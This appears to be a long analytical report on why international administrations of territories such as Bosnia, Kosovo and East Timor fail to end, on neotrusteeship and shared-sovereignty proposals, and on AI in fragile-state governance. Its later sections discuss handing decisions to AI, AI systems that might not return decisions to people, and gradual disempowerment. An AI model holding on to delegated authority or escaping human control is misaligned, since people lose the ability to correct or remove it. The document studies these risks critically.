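**One unmet condition can block closure.** Republika Srpska's leaders want the High Representative gone more than anyone, yet their refusal to accept a state property law helps keep the office open. They refuse partly because they want the property and partly because conceding it would not guarantee that the office closes.

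Suppose the outsiders will leave only when seven conditions are met, and a leader who wants them to leave can meet one by giving up something valuable. If each of the other six has an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance that all six are met is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The concession is worth making only if the leader values the outsiders' departure almost four times as much as what they would give up. Each added condition weakens the incentive to meet the others. A politician who wants the outsiders to stay needs to block only one condition.

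### Designs that the evidence favours

The evidence favours a few changes, though it comes from a small number of territories that differed in many other ways.

If a mandate expires by default, those who want to stay have to justify extending it. There is only weak evidence from past missions that this helps end them. UNTAET had such a mandate and closed, while UNMIK and the OHR, whose mandates continue by default, are still open. But the governments behind UNTAET also agreed on East Timor's independence, which would probably have ended the mission either way. The case for automatic expiry therefore depends mostly on the incentives it creates.

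The risk is that a veto ends a territory's protection along with its foreign government. Separate mandates could reduce that risk by letting the power to govern lapse while troops and monitors stay. Bosnia has roughly the reverse arrangement, in which the High Representative's powers have no expiry date but the EU's troops need a new Security Council authorisation every year. The Council granted one every year from 2004 to 2025, though in 2021 Russia used the renewal to have references to the High Representative removed from the resolution.

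Outside assessors also look promising. Eide, who did not work for UNMIK, could say both that Kosovo had not met many of its standards and that the UN should stop waiting for it to do so. His review ended a deadlock that years of UNMIK's own assessments had not. But this is one case, and it helped that Western governments were already tired of the policy. An assessor also needs independent information, which the Permanent Mandates Commission lacked when it judged Iraq in 1931.

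The evidence for partial transfer is better. Kosovo's ministries kept working when UNMIK lost its governing role in 2008, and West Germany governed itself for decades while the Allies held a shrinking set of reserved powers. An administrator who hands over each field when it is ready can give up control of the schools while the courts are still failing. The last few powers are the hardest to hand over, as Kosovo showed. In Brčko, the foreign supervisor suspended his work in 2012, but the arbitration tribunal kept its authority over the district. In 2025 the supervisor was still writing to Republika Srpska's government about its proposed office in the district.

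In October 2026, Christopher Geidt, a member of the House of Lords and former private secretary to Queen Elizabeth II, proposed combining a date with a standard by appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline (Klix.ba, *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR*, 2026). A single task would leave fewer items to block. But the Steering Board would have to close the office at the deadline even if the task were unfinished, because otherwise anyone who wanted the office to stay open could keep it open by blocking the task.

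## The debate over neotrusteeship and shared sovereignty

Exit criteria such as the 5+2 conditions assume that an administration should end and that a fully sovereign state should replace it. In 2004, while the United States was trying to rebuild Afghanistan and Iraq, several academics questioned that assumption. They expected outsiders to go on governing failed states, or parts of them, and proposed better ways to do it.

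### A lead state and a rising bill

In *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (2004), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin gave the name neotrusteeship to the mixture of foreign and local government in places such as Bosnia, Kosovo and Sierra Leone. Foreigners controlled much of politics and the economy there, as colonial rulers once had. But many states and organisations shared that control, usually sought a legal mandate for it, and wanted to leave quickly.

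Fearon and Laitin thought more of these missions were practically inevitable. A collapsed state harms many countries, but seldom harms any one of them enough to justify the cost of intervening alone. They therefore wanted countries to share the cost, with one major power or regional organisation in command, preferably one with a strong interest in the territory. They opposed giving the lead to the UN because a force fighting insurgents has to take sides, and the UN would lose its value as a mediator. Troops lent to the UN also take orders from their own governments, which slows decisions in a crisis.

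India's ambassador to the UN had complained that interested neighbours are often part of the problem. Fearon and Laitin accepted this but thought the alternative was often no mission. They suggested a new UN body, modelled on the Trusteeship Council, that could investigate the state leading a mission and expose abuses but not prosecute anyone.

Later events undermined their main example of such monitoring, the UN observers who watched Russian-led peacekeepers in Georgia. Fearon and Laitin believed this scrutiny had persuaded Russia to give up hope of taking the breakaway region of Abkhazia. In 2008 Russia went to war with Georgia and recognised Abkhazia as independent, and the next year it vetoed an extension of the observers' mandate. Fearon and Laitin had themselves recognised that the observers' reliance on the peacekeepers for protection was the weak point.

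Fearon and Laitin called the search for an exit strategy "delusional" if it meant returning full control of security to local authorities by a date in the near future. A state that cannot police its countryside will not learn to do so in a year or two, and its leader may not want it to. If foreign troops keep him in power, a capable local army threatens him, because the foreign troops may then go home and the army's officers may overthrow him.

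"Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States," a 2004 paper by James Fearon and David Laitin, proposed that after a grace period the rebuilt state pay a growing share of the peacekeeping mission's cost, partly through loans from the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. The state's leaders would then have a reason to replace the foreigners, and its taxpayers would have a reason to watch how the government spent their money. In places with disputed borders, such as Kosovo and Bosnia, Fearon and Laitin doubted that outsiders could ever leave completely, and preferred a state that many international organisations would continue to monitor.

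Suppose a foreign force costs $100 million a year and a local force could do the same job for $40 million. While donors pay the whole bill, replacing the foreign force costs the government $40 million and saves it nothing. Once the government pays more than 40% of the bill, replacing the force is cheaper. But if the leader would pay another $50 million a year to avoid the risk of a coup, he will keep the foreign force until the government's share reaches 90%, which a poor country may be unable to afford. The charge gives leaders the least incentive to replace the foreign force where they most fear their own soldiers, as they often do after a civil war.

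Nobody has tried the scheme on a large scale. Afghanistan, one of Fearon and Laitin's cases, shows the problem the scheme was meant to solve. Foreign grants paid for about three-quarters of public spending there, and the army collapsed in August 2021 as American troops were leaving.

### Shared sovereignty

Stephen Krasner of Stanford thought that both governance aid and temporary administration had failed. Brooks cites his observation that only a minority of 124 peacebuilding attempts since the Second World War had succeeded. In *Sharing Sovereignty*, Krasner (2004) partly blamed the rule that every recognised state must run its own affairs without interference.

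Under shared sovereignty, a recognised government signs an agreement that gives outsiders authority over one area of government, such as the courts, customs or oil revenue. The country keeps its own government and its seat at the UN. Foreign judges might sit in its commercial court, or a foreign official might have to countersign government cheques.

A ruler might agree to share sovereignty with outsiders because he cannot make a believable promise alone. Krasner (2005), in *Building Democracy After Conflict*, argued that leaders of badly governed countries have little reason to strike lasting bargains with their own people, because their borders are secure and they can live on aid and raw material exports. Outsiders working inside the country's institutions could make such a bargain hold, which would benefit both the leaders and their people.

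Krasner responded to the exit problem by proposing arrangements with no planned exit. In *Governance Failures and Alternatives to Sovereignty*, he described outsiders taking part in government on a "quasi permanent basis". The host government's consent makes this more acceptable than imposed rule, but the government can later withdraw it.

The World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline after Chad passed a law in 1999 that reserved most of the revenue for purposes such as health and education, with a committee to approve the spending. In 2005, facing a rebellion, the government decided to spend more on security, and it changed the law soon afterwards. The Bank temporarily suspended its loans. By 2008, high oil prices had given the government enough money to do without the Bank, which was supposed to restrain its spending. Chad repaid the pipeline loans early that year, and the arrangement ended.

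### An elected foreigner

In May 2004, the economist Raghuram Rajan proposed letting voters choose their foreign ruler. He was then the International Monetary Fund's chief economist but was speaking for himself, according to the Center for Global Development's *Failed States, Vicious Cycles, and a Proposal* (2004).

In *Failed States, Vicious Cycles, and a Proposal*, Rajan (2011) describes a cycle in which former warlords keep returning to power. People with property or skills can hold a leader to account, but few people in a failed state have either. Each warlord weakens institutions further and leaves people poorer, so the next one meets even less resistance. Rajan argues that a neutral outsider could break the cycle by building basic institutions and spreading economic power more widely.

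The UN might propose candidates, or retired leaders from other countries might stand. They would run against local politicians, and the winner would govern for a fixed term, so the exit would be automatic.

No failed state has tried this. The plan gives the foreigner a stronger claim to rule than any UN administrator has had, but it depends on a fair election in a country where armed men may control the polling stations. Liberians elected a warlord in 1997 partly because they feared he would go back to war if he lost. A foreign president would also need soldiers who obeyed him, who would probably come from abroad. One term would leave little time to spread wealth, so the warlords could wait for it to end.

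### The case against outside rule

In *Why International Trusteeship Fails* (2014), David Lake and Christopher Fariss dispute the idea that an interested state makes a good trustee, arguing that supporters of trusteeship overlook the self-interest of trustees and local politicians. A state that pays to govern another country usually wants something from it, such as military bases or a friendly foreign policy. It will favour local leaders who provide this, even if the population wants something different. Those leaders then lose support at home and depend more on the trustee.

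Fearon and Laitin's plan relies on the most interested state because it is the most likely to send troops, but that state also has the strongest reason to install a compliant government. Sierra Leone is their best counterexample. Britain, the former colonial power, rescued a failing UN mission there in 2000, and the country has since changed governments peacefully more than once. But Britain left an elected president in office, so it was helping a government more than ruling as a trustee.

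Lake and Fariss also tested whether trusteeship builds stronger states. They matched countries that had been under trusteeship with similar ones that had not, then compared how well each provided public services. They found no evidence that the trusteeship countries did better. This seriously weakens the claim that outside rule will produce a capable state. It does not show that the trustees' interests were to blame, since capacity substitution or short missions could lead to the same result.

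The political theorist William Bain objects to trusteeship even when the trustee is honest and competent. In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), he argues that it treats adults as wards who cannot judge their own interests. The Carnegie Council's review of the book says he traces the idea from the colonial agreements of the late nineteenth century through the League mandates to the UN missions. King Leopold of Belgium used the colonial agreements to justify his exploitation of the Congo, and Britain later cited them to condemn it. The UN General Assembly rejected this reasoning in 1960, declaring that a lack of preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

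Bain's objection is strongest where nobody asked the inhabitants, as in Kosovo. It is weaker where they voted for the arrangement, and it would mostly not apply to Rajan's elected foreigner. People living under a militia are not governing themselves either, so refusing to send a trustee does not necessarily give them more say.

David Chandler, a British political scientist, criticized Western governments for exercising power without responsibility. He argued in *Empire in Denial* (2006) that they direct weak states while describing their role as partnership or capacity building, which leaves local politicians to take the blame for policies they did not choose. Krasner had come close to recommending this when he advised policymakers to call shared sovereignty "partnerships", because the word would make it easier to say one thing and do another.

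Chandler's criticism fits Bosnia better than East Timor, where everyone knew the UN was in charge. A single lead state would at least be easy to blame. Shared sovereignty is more open to the criticism, because voters may not know whether a minister or a foreign adviser made a decision.

Outsiders can also gain power after they arrive. Ford and Oppenheim, in *Neotrusteeship or Mistrusteeship?*, accept that trusteeship may work but warn of "authority creep", in which a mission that began with limited control takes on more. The High Representative's acquisition of the Bonn powers is an example.

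Logan and Preble, in *Fixing failed states*, reject the project itself. They deny that failed states in general threaten the rest of the world, and call the arguments for fixing them "a sea of confusion". If they are right, Fearon and Laitin lose their reason for expecting governments to pay, but the humanitarian case for helping the inhabitants remains.

### Kosovo and East Timor compared

Lise Morjé Howard (2013), in *State-building through neotrusteeship*, tested Fearon and Laitin's claims on the two places where outsiders had taken the most control. She chose them because both were small, poor territories that had tried to break away from a larger state, and their recent histories were similar.

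Kosovo should have done better than East Timor, because its people were more educated, its roads and power supply were better, and its richer neighbours had a direct interest in its success. It also received about $14 billion in aid, nearly three times as much as East Timor. Yet unemployment in Kosovo had stayed above 40% for more than a decade, and the World Bank classed 45% of the population as poor. Howard judged that East Timor's state and economy were slowly growing stronger while Kosovo's were not.

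Howard blamed much of the difference on divided command. In Kosovo, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe each ran part of the administration, and NATO's troops answered to none of them. In East Timor, the UN ran almost everything. She concluded that a centralised mission under the UN was the more promising model, which is nearly the opposite of Fearon and Laitin's advice about leadership.

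The comparison between Kosovo and East Timor is weaker evidence than it looks. Kosovo received more aid per person, but because it also had more people, the gap per person was smaller than the gap in total aid. The division of labour in Kosovo partly reflected a disagreement over independence, which a clearer chain of command would not have settled. Australia, a neighbour with its own interests in East Timor, led the troops who restored order there in 1999 and again in 2006.

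A researcher repeating the comparison now might rank the two economies the other way round. By 2023 Kosovo's unemployment had fallen to roughly 11%, and its income per person was several times Timor-Leste's. Timor-Leste's politics have been calmer, but its oil money is running out.

### Outsiders by invitation

Most governments would refuse a UN administration, but some have invited foreigners to do particular jobs. John Ciorciari's *Introduction for Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* describes this as a middle path between technical assistance and full international administration. With the government's consent, foreigners work beside local officials and use powers that normally belong to the state. War on the Rocks' *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* lists Cambodia, Liberia and Guatemala among his cases.

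The political scientist Aila Matanock calls such deals governance delegation agreements, which are treaties that give outsiders legal authority inside a state for a fixed term. She argued in 2014 that they can succeed at simple tasks and, under some conditions, at complex ones. A ruling coalition has to approve the treaty, which gives the foreigners some legitimacy from the start. Her evidence comes from case studies, so it is better for understanding how these agreements work than for estimating how often they succeed.

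In *External Actors State Building and Service Provision*, Krasner and Risse (2014) argue that successful external state-building depends on legitimacy, a task that is not too complex, and well-organised institutions with enough resources. Collecting guns should therefore be easier than reforming courts, because the task is less complex.

In Solomon Islands, a Pacific country, fighting between militias from two islands killed about 200 people from 1998 to 2003, and armed men were extorting money from the treasury. The government asked Australia for help. In July 2003 parliament unanimously passed a law admitting a regional mission, RAMSI, which began with more than 2,000 soldiers, police and civilians. Within months it had collected thousands of guns and arrested the main militia leaders. Australians then took posts in the police, courts and finance ministry, while Solomon Islanders still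 ran the government.

RAMSI stayed for fourteen years. Riots destroyed much of the capital's Chinatown in 2006, and Prime Minister Manasseh Sogavare spent the next year trying to reduce Australia's influence over the mission. The troops left in 2013, ordinary aid programmes took over most of the civilian work, and the last police left on schedule in June 2017. When riots broke out again in November 2021, Sogavare, who was back in office, asked Australia for police and soldiers under a new security treaty, and they began arriving the next day. RAMSI ended the militia war, but the political rivalries behind the riots continued after it left.

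The UN and the Guatemalan government agreed in December 2006 to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala, known by its Spanish initials CICIG, and it began work the following year. Its foreign and Guatemalan investigators looked into criminal networks inside the state, but local prosecutors had to bring the charges. Guatemala's Constitutional Court had rejected an earlier version that would have let the foreigners prosecute on their own.

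In 2015 CICIG and the attorney general's office exposed a customs fraud that led to the resignation and arrest of President Otto Pérez Molina. The International Crisis Group, a research organisation, estimated in 2018 that the commission's work had helped prevent more than 4,500 murders. In polls, about 70% of Guatemalans supported the commission.

In 2017 CICIG asked for President Jimmy Morales's immunity to be lifted so that it could investigate his campaign funds. He tried to expel its head, the Colombian jurist Iván Velásquez, but the Constitutional Court stopped him. In 2018 Morales refused to renew CICIG's two-year mandate, which lapsed in September 2019. Guatemalan prosecutors then began pursuing cases against people who had worked with the commission, and dozens of judges and prosecutors fled the country.

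CICIG closed because it lost the president's consent, which was decisive under the agreement. It kept the public's support, so the loss of local backing that Lake and Fariss's argument predicts was not the cause. A ruling coalition can let outsiders in, but a later leader may withdraw that approval once they investigate him.

Other invited missions have ended in similar ways:

| Arrangement | What the outsiders did | How it ended |
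|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea, 2004–2005 | Australian police patrolled with local officers | The Supreme Court ruled their immunity unconstitutional, and Australia withdrew them |
| Liberia, 2005–2010 | Foreign experts countersigned spending by ministries and state companies | It wound down as Liberia qualified for debt relief |
| Honduras, 2016–2020 | A regional commission investigated corruption with local prosecutors | The government did not renew it after it accused members of congress |

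Liberia's government had good reason to cooperate to the end because debt relief depended on sound finances. The commissions in Honduras and Guatemala threatened powerful politicians and offered them nothing comparable.

### What a few cases can show

Researchers still know little about how well such arrangements work. *Untouchable Forces* (2020) noted that scholars had only just begun to study the question, and compared its findings with evidence that foreign funding of charities may weaken public services. Howard studied two cases and acknowledges that there were many more possible causes than cases. Adding older or milder administrations enlarges the sample but mixes very different kinds of rule.

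Governments' choice of where to send missions also distorts comparisons between countries that had one and countries that did not. Suppose a mission always raises the chance of lasting peace by 20 percentage points, and that without one the chance is 30% in some countries and 50% in others. If governments send missions only to the harder countries, both groups end up at 50% and the missions appear useless. If they send missions only to the easier countries, the two groups end up at 70% and 30%, and the missions appear twice as effective as they are.

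Outsiders mostly take over governments after a collapse, when the prospects are poor, but they also pick places they care about, and those get more money and troops. Europe's interest in Kosovo brought it aid that Somalia never received, along with a dispute over its status. Lake and Fariss reduced this selection problem by matching similar countries. However, researchers can match countries only on factors that someone has measured, such as income, and these usually don't include a sponsor's patience or a warlord's willingness to stop fighting.

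Invited missions also have a selection problem. A government that asks for foreign investigators may already want reform, or may be desperate enough to accept it. RAMSI's early success may be weak evidence of what would happen in a country whose leaders had to be pushed into signing.

There is stronger evidence that international missions keep the peace than that they govern well. Howard notes that most studies find that large UN peace operations make peace more likely. Someone could accept that finding and still doubt that foreigners should run a country's ministries.

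### Smaller missions and narrower aims

By 2025 governments had little interest in governing foreign territories, with Gaza's Board of Peace the exception. The United States had turned away from nation-building, and in October the UN announced that it would withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers because it was short of money. In Haiti, where gangs controlled most of the capital, the Security Council authorised a force of up to 5,550 people in September but left Haitians in charge of the government.

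Seth Kaplan (2025), in *Piecemeal Transitions in an Age of State Disintegration*, argues that these limits should shape policy. He calls the belief that outsiders can help rebuild broken states "misplaced". Cheap weapons and mobile phones have strengthened militias and gangs. Rival powers back different sides, and Western governments are less willing to intervene. He would build on whatever already works, such as a well-run city or a local truce, and give national governments fewer duties.

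Kaplan suggests that the weakest governments could manage their courts or finances jointly with foreign partners until they could do it alone, and he proposes a supreme court for Syria with outside backing. This is close to Krasner's shared sovereignty, except that Kaplan expects the foreigners to leave eventually. He cites Guatemala and Solomon Islands as places that have shared power with outside organisations, but does not discuss why Guatemala stopped doing so.

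He would also allow new borders in a few hopeless cases. Yoo had already argued in *Fixing Failed States* (2010) that some states fail because their borders do not fit their politics, and that strong countries should be free to help create smaller states. Brooks went further in 2005, suggesting that some populations might do better living indefinitely without a state of their own, under an international trusteeship or attached to a willing country. An administrator there would have no state to hand power to, so the inhabitants would need another way to remove a bad administrator.

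Kaplan's approach is cheaper than neotrusteeship and wastes less of what people have already built. But it could leave them under whichever militia controls their town, since the strongest local groups would make the deals. Joint management also needs a government with the authority to agree to it, and Haiti, one of his examples, had no elected national officials when he wrote.

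## AI in the government of fragile states, and proposals to give AI authority

Governments now send fewer people abroad to run fragile states, but officials in those states have started using AI systems in their work. No AI system governs a state, but in late 2026 some of the people closest to the technology were arguing over whether humanity should eventually let AI systems govern it.

### AI in the courts

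Some AI reached the courts of fragile states without any official decision. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations*, call this "shadow AI". They interviewed 35 people for DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on reforming police and courts. One interviewee, who works for an international organisation, had heard separately from judges in Yemen and Sudan who wanted AI training so they could get through more work. The study uses the World Bank's 2024 list of fragile and conflict-affected states, which includes Kosovo, Iraq and Timor-Leste, three of the four territories that outsiders governed around the turn of the century.

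In a UNESCO survey of 563 judicial professionals in 96 countries, 44% said they had used AI tools in their work, and 73% said no rules governed their use. The survey covered rich and poor countries, so it does not give a rate for fragile states.

Officials use AI more where the state already keeps digital records. Ukraine held more than 2.5 million hearings through its electronic court system in 2024. It now expects judges to have digital skills, partly because chatbots sometimes invent precedents. Investigators of war crimes in Syria use AI to sort evidence and identify weapons, places and people.

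Walsh and de Klerk Wolters think refusing to use AI would also do harm, because so many people in these countries cannot get legal help. More than two decades after the UN set up Timor-Leste's courts, the formal justice system is still "a distant reality" for most of the population. A chatbot on a phone could at least explain a law or draft a claim. There is some evidence, mostly from richer countries, that AI makes courts faster, but little on whether people trust those courts more.

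The risks are also greater in fragile states. AI tools make more mistakes in languages with little written material, which many of these populations speak. More than a third of these states have no data protection law. Contracts with AI suppliers often run for years and are hard to leave, and a supplier may hold a country's court records with no obligation to keep them safe.

### Payroll in Kurdistan

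The Kurdistan Region of Iraq has built digital systems that would make a larger role for AI possible. Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, reports that the regional government has issued biometric identity cards to over a million people. Its digital payroll programme, MyAccount, serves more than 800,000 civil servants, pensioners and other recipients. She says the government may soon have to decide whether to add AI to MyAccount, but does not report that it has done so.

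The region also suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. Officials might therefore have to question or override an AI system while the network was down and records were incomplete. Rich governments can hire auditors and security specialists to handle this, but a government under attack may have none available.

### Advice, execution and decision

An AI system that flags a suspicious salary for an official to check gives advice. One that pays the salaries officials have approved carries out their decisions. A system that stops a salary by itself makes a decision, even if ministers wrote the general rule it applies.

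An AI system's advice can in effect become the decision without any change in the law. In Shanghai, police, prosecutors and judges must use an AI tool called the 206 System for common types of criminal case. The judge still gives the verdict, but the system takes "judgement deviation" into account. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters report fears that this discourages judges from rejecting its recommendations.

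Even without such pressure, an official may have good reason to defer. Suppose an AI system judges whether people qualify for a pension and is wrong 2% of the time, while an official judging independently is wrong 10% of the time. Only the official is right in 1.8% of all cases, and only the system is right in 9.8%, so when they disagree, the system is right about 84% of the time. A conscientious official would usually accept its answer, and might eventually stop forming an opinion first. The system would then be making the decisions, although the official would still hold the legal power to make them. Deferring would be a mistake if the supplier had measured the 2% error rate in a country with better records.

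Albania, which is not on the fragile states list, gave an AI system the title of minister in September 2025. Prime Minister Edi Rama put Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, in charge of public procurement and promised that it would make tenders free of corruption. But the decree on his new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a person still held the legal authority. Such a system also offers little protection against corruption among the people who run it. That December, a court put the director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into rigged tenders.

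The United Arab Emirates has the broader aim of using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its national sectors by 2028, and the emirate of Abu Dhabi wants to be an "AI native government" by 2027. Both targets concern how officials deliver services, and the country's rulers have not proposed to give up power.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Researchers use "handoff" to mean giving AI systems trust, decision-making power or both. In a trust handoff, people put an AI system in a position where it could do them serious harm and they could not stop it. In a decision handoff, the system makes the decisions, either openly or because the people in charge approve whatever it recommends.

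Either kind of handoff can happen without the other. A payroll system might follow ministers' rules exactly and still be able to corrupt every record in the country. A system that chooses which roads to repair first makes decisions, but engineers can change the list the following week. Trustworthiness alone does not justify a decision handoff. An honest and obedient chief executive can still take a charity in a direction its board regrets, and an AI system could do the same with a government.

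Critics find the idea of a trust handoff imprecise. They note that a company's employees could ruin it by acting together, but few people would say that its shareholders had handed over control. Laws and wages make such a revolt unlikely. The critics prefer to ask how strong the checks on an AI system are, and whether power lies with one system or several competing ones.

### Can people take the decisions back?

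Handback is the return of decisions from AI systems to people. A system might return them voluntarily, or people might take them back. If a system would not return decisions, people are protected only if they are able to take them back.

One 2026 argument is that people should keep their own decision-making institutions after a handoff because handback is likely enough to justify it. One reply is that institutions can formally survive while the people in them lose the ability to govern. After a handoff, officials would mostly review proposals from AI systems. But people learn to judge difficult work by doing similar work themselves, and AI systems would probably take over the hardest decisions first. The officials' reviews might still sound competent long after the officials could no longer write such proposals themselves.

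If the AI systems performed well, the loss of skills would go unnoticed, and paying people to maintain them would look wasteful. Nobody has tested this prediction on a government, but capacity substitution had a similar effect under human administrators. To keep their skills, officials would have to keep handling some difficult cases from start to finish, even when the AI systems could do them faster and better.

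### The argument over handover

The writer Scott Alexander, whose essays are widely read in Silicon Valley, published *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its distinction between successionism and handoverism. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverism holds that humans should put their own interests first, but might serve those interests best by giving control to aligned AI systems, which reliably act as people intend. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

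He described five versions of it, including "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model. In the fifth, "God", people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned and ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

The blogger Matthew Adelstein argued on moral grounds for handoff in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation where he had been a visiting scholar. He thinks that locking in today's human values forever would be a catastrophe, because some of them are probably wrong. He would rather build AI systems that people trust to reason about morality, and let those systems make the most important decisions. He leans towards asking them to do what is objectively good, which he expects to match what humans would want after enough reflection. His interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AI systems could check their own moral reasoning well enough.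 People might also be unable to recognise better moral reasoning than their own.

Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed an argument from democracy. If AI systems become conscious beings with a right to vote, and greatly outnumber humans, refusing them power would disenfranchise most of the population. In a country with one million people and nine million such beings, majority rule would already hand power to the AI systems. The argument fails if AI systems have no interests of their own. A practical problem is that anyone who could afford to run more copies could create more voters.

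In *Handing over humanity*, the biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objected that most of humanity would never have consented to such a government. She could not see what democracy would mean under it, or how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. She called the promised utopia "much closer to a kind of dystopia". According to Parekh, she estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the main companies holds some version of the view. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the figure is at best a rough impression.

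An elected AI president would answer part of Teslo's objection, much as Rajan's elected foreigner would make outside rule more legitimate. But voters would have to be able to remove it, and they might have no way to remove a godlike AI that had been told to do as it saw fit.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that handover to AI is a bad outcome but thinks the usual alternatives are worse or would soon collapse, except for not building superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). He discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to keep humans in control through better monitoring and by keeping aligned AI systems ahead of dangerous ones. He points out that this would require limiting the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to do. Mowshowitz's argument depends on companies continuing to build more powerful systems. If governments could stop them, his preferred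 alternative would be available.

### Amodei's denial

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the dispute on 25 November, the day *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at the company thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. He replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He also rejected giving up self-determination or legitimacy to make society safer or more efficient.

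When Dario Amodei denied wanting humans to surrender free will to AI, he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, cites a 2023 Anthropic slide about an imagined "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the company fully approved the slide and finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

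Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern people and letting it do more of their work. The distinction is clear when an AI system drives a car, but much less clear when one delays a civil servant's salary. The system would be doing a clerk's job, but the civil servant would experience the delay as a government decision.

### States that need their people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of a state without anyone handing power to AI systems or the systems seizing it. Governments serve their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If AI systems did most of the work and the companies that owned them paid most of the taxes, a government would lose less when its citizens went on strike. Automating the police and army would also make it less dependent on people who might refuse an order.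 Citizens could still vote, but they would have less power to make a government respect the result.

Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. For instance, companies that gained from automation could use their wealth to shape the law. Each change might seem reasonable at the time, but the combined loss of human influence could become permanent.

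Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government with enough oil money depends less on its taxpayers. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, though, so strong institutions can survive such a change. Fragile states often lack those institutions, and many of their governments already rely on aid or mineral exports. Their people would start with less influence over the government, and AI could remove much of it.

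### How an AI system might come to run a collapsed state

The debate about handing authority to AI is mostly about humanity as a whole and hardly covers collapsed states. An AI system could still come to govern such a state through an invitation, a foreign intervention or gradual reliance on AI.

A weak government might invite an AI system to run its customs or treasury, as Solomon Islands and Guatemala invited foreign officials. Rival ministers might accept a system that belonged to no clan or party. They would still have to agree on who could change its instructions, and a country without a recognised government would have nobody to make the agreement. Parliament could later cancel the agreement, but doing so would be safe only if somebody else could still collect the customs duties.

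An outside power might instead install an AI system after an invasion or under a UN mandate. UNTAET had very few staff outside East Timor's capital in its first months, whereas an AI system could work in every district at once and speak more of the local languages than most foreign officials. It would still need troops to enforce its decisions, and enemies could attack its electricity supply and data centres. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, Aqrawi-Whitcomb reports. A mandate as loosely worded as that of Gaza's Board of Peace would allow such a system. The power that installed the system could write its instructions and still present its decisions as neutral.

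AI seems most likely to gain authority through gradual reliance, because governments are already building the systems that would make this possible. A finance ministry might use AI to find duplicate salaries, then let it suspend suspicious payments, and later let it draft the budget because no official understood the accounts. No minister would have proposed an AI government, so no founding resolution would set an end date, and a supplier's contract might make it expensive to stop using the system.

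Aqrawi-Whitcomb wants governments to insist on a few safeguards before they sign such contracts. Suppliers would have to disclose where their data came from and keep a log of decisions. The contract would name who could pause or reverse a decision and explain how the service would continue if the network failed. She warns against long lists of rules that only the largest companies could meet. But a government has the most bargaining power before it signs, and much less once hundreds of thousands of people depend on the system for their pay.

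## Which lessons carry over to AI administrators, and which do not

The record of the UN missions, the High Representative and the CPA suggests an argument against letting an AI system run a failed state, even for a short time. It has five premises:

1. When a state collapses, people inside and outside it want somebody else to govern.
2. They grant power broadly and quickly, before anyone has settled how it will end.
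3. While outsiders do the work, local people lose the ability to govern or never gain it.
4. The inhabitants cannot hold the administrator to account.
5. The administration outlasts the emergency, or its laws do.

If all five hold for AI, a government that installed a system for two years should expect it to remain in place much longer. No published work appears to make this comparison at length. Applying the premises to AI therefore requires inference, with some help from research on how legislatures control expert agencies and on what gives anyone a right to govern.

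### Collapse and the grant of power

Governments had largely lost interest in running foreign territories by 2025, partly because of the expense, and a cheap AI administrator could revive that interest. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that long wars draw staff, money and political attention away from administration, which makes AI systems attractive substitutes for officials. They call this part of their paper the most speculative. Leaders at war might also be warier than usual of a system they cannot predict.

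Replacing international civilian staff with AI would save less than it might seem. By La'o Hamutuk's figures, their pay accounted for about $112 million of UNTAET's $563 million budget for 2000–01. A free AI system that replaced all of them would have cut the budget by about a fifth, and the troops would have cost the same.

Local leaders might also refuse an AI administrator. Ford and Oppenheim report that in January 2008 Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai, rejected Paddy Ashdown as UN envoy because he feared that Ashdown would arrive with the powers he had held in Bosnia. A president who had watched an AI system overrule ministers in a neighboring country could react the same way.

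Once an AI system is in place, a crisis can increase its influence. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) predicts that crises give AI systems, and whoever holds the most data, disproportionate authority over what counts as true. In a country whose ministries have burned down, the system with the only working records would in effect decide who was a civil servant.

American administrative law offers a way to limit delegated power. Congress creates agencies that know more about their fields than it does, but it must give each one an "intelligible principle" to follow. On major questions, courts expect Congress to be explicit about what it is delegating. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests similar limits for AI systems that help to regulate AI, with some decisions reserved for people. These limits would also suit an AI system running a customs service.

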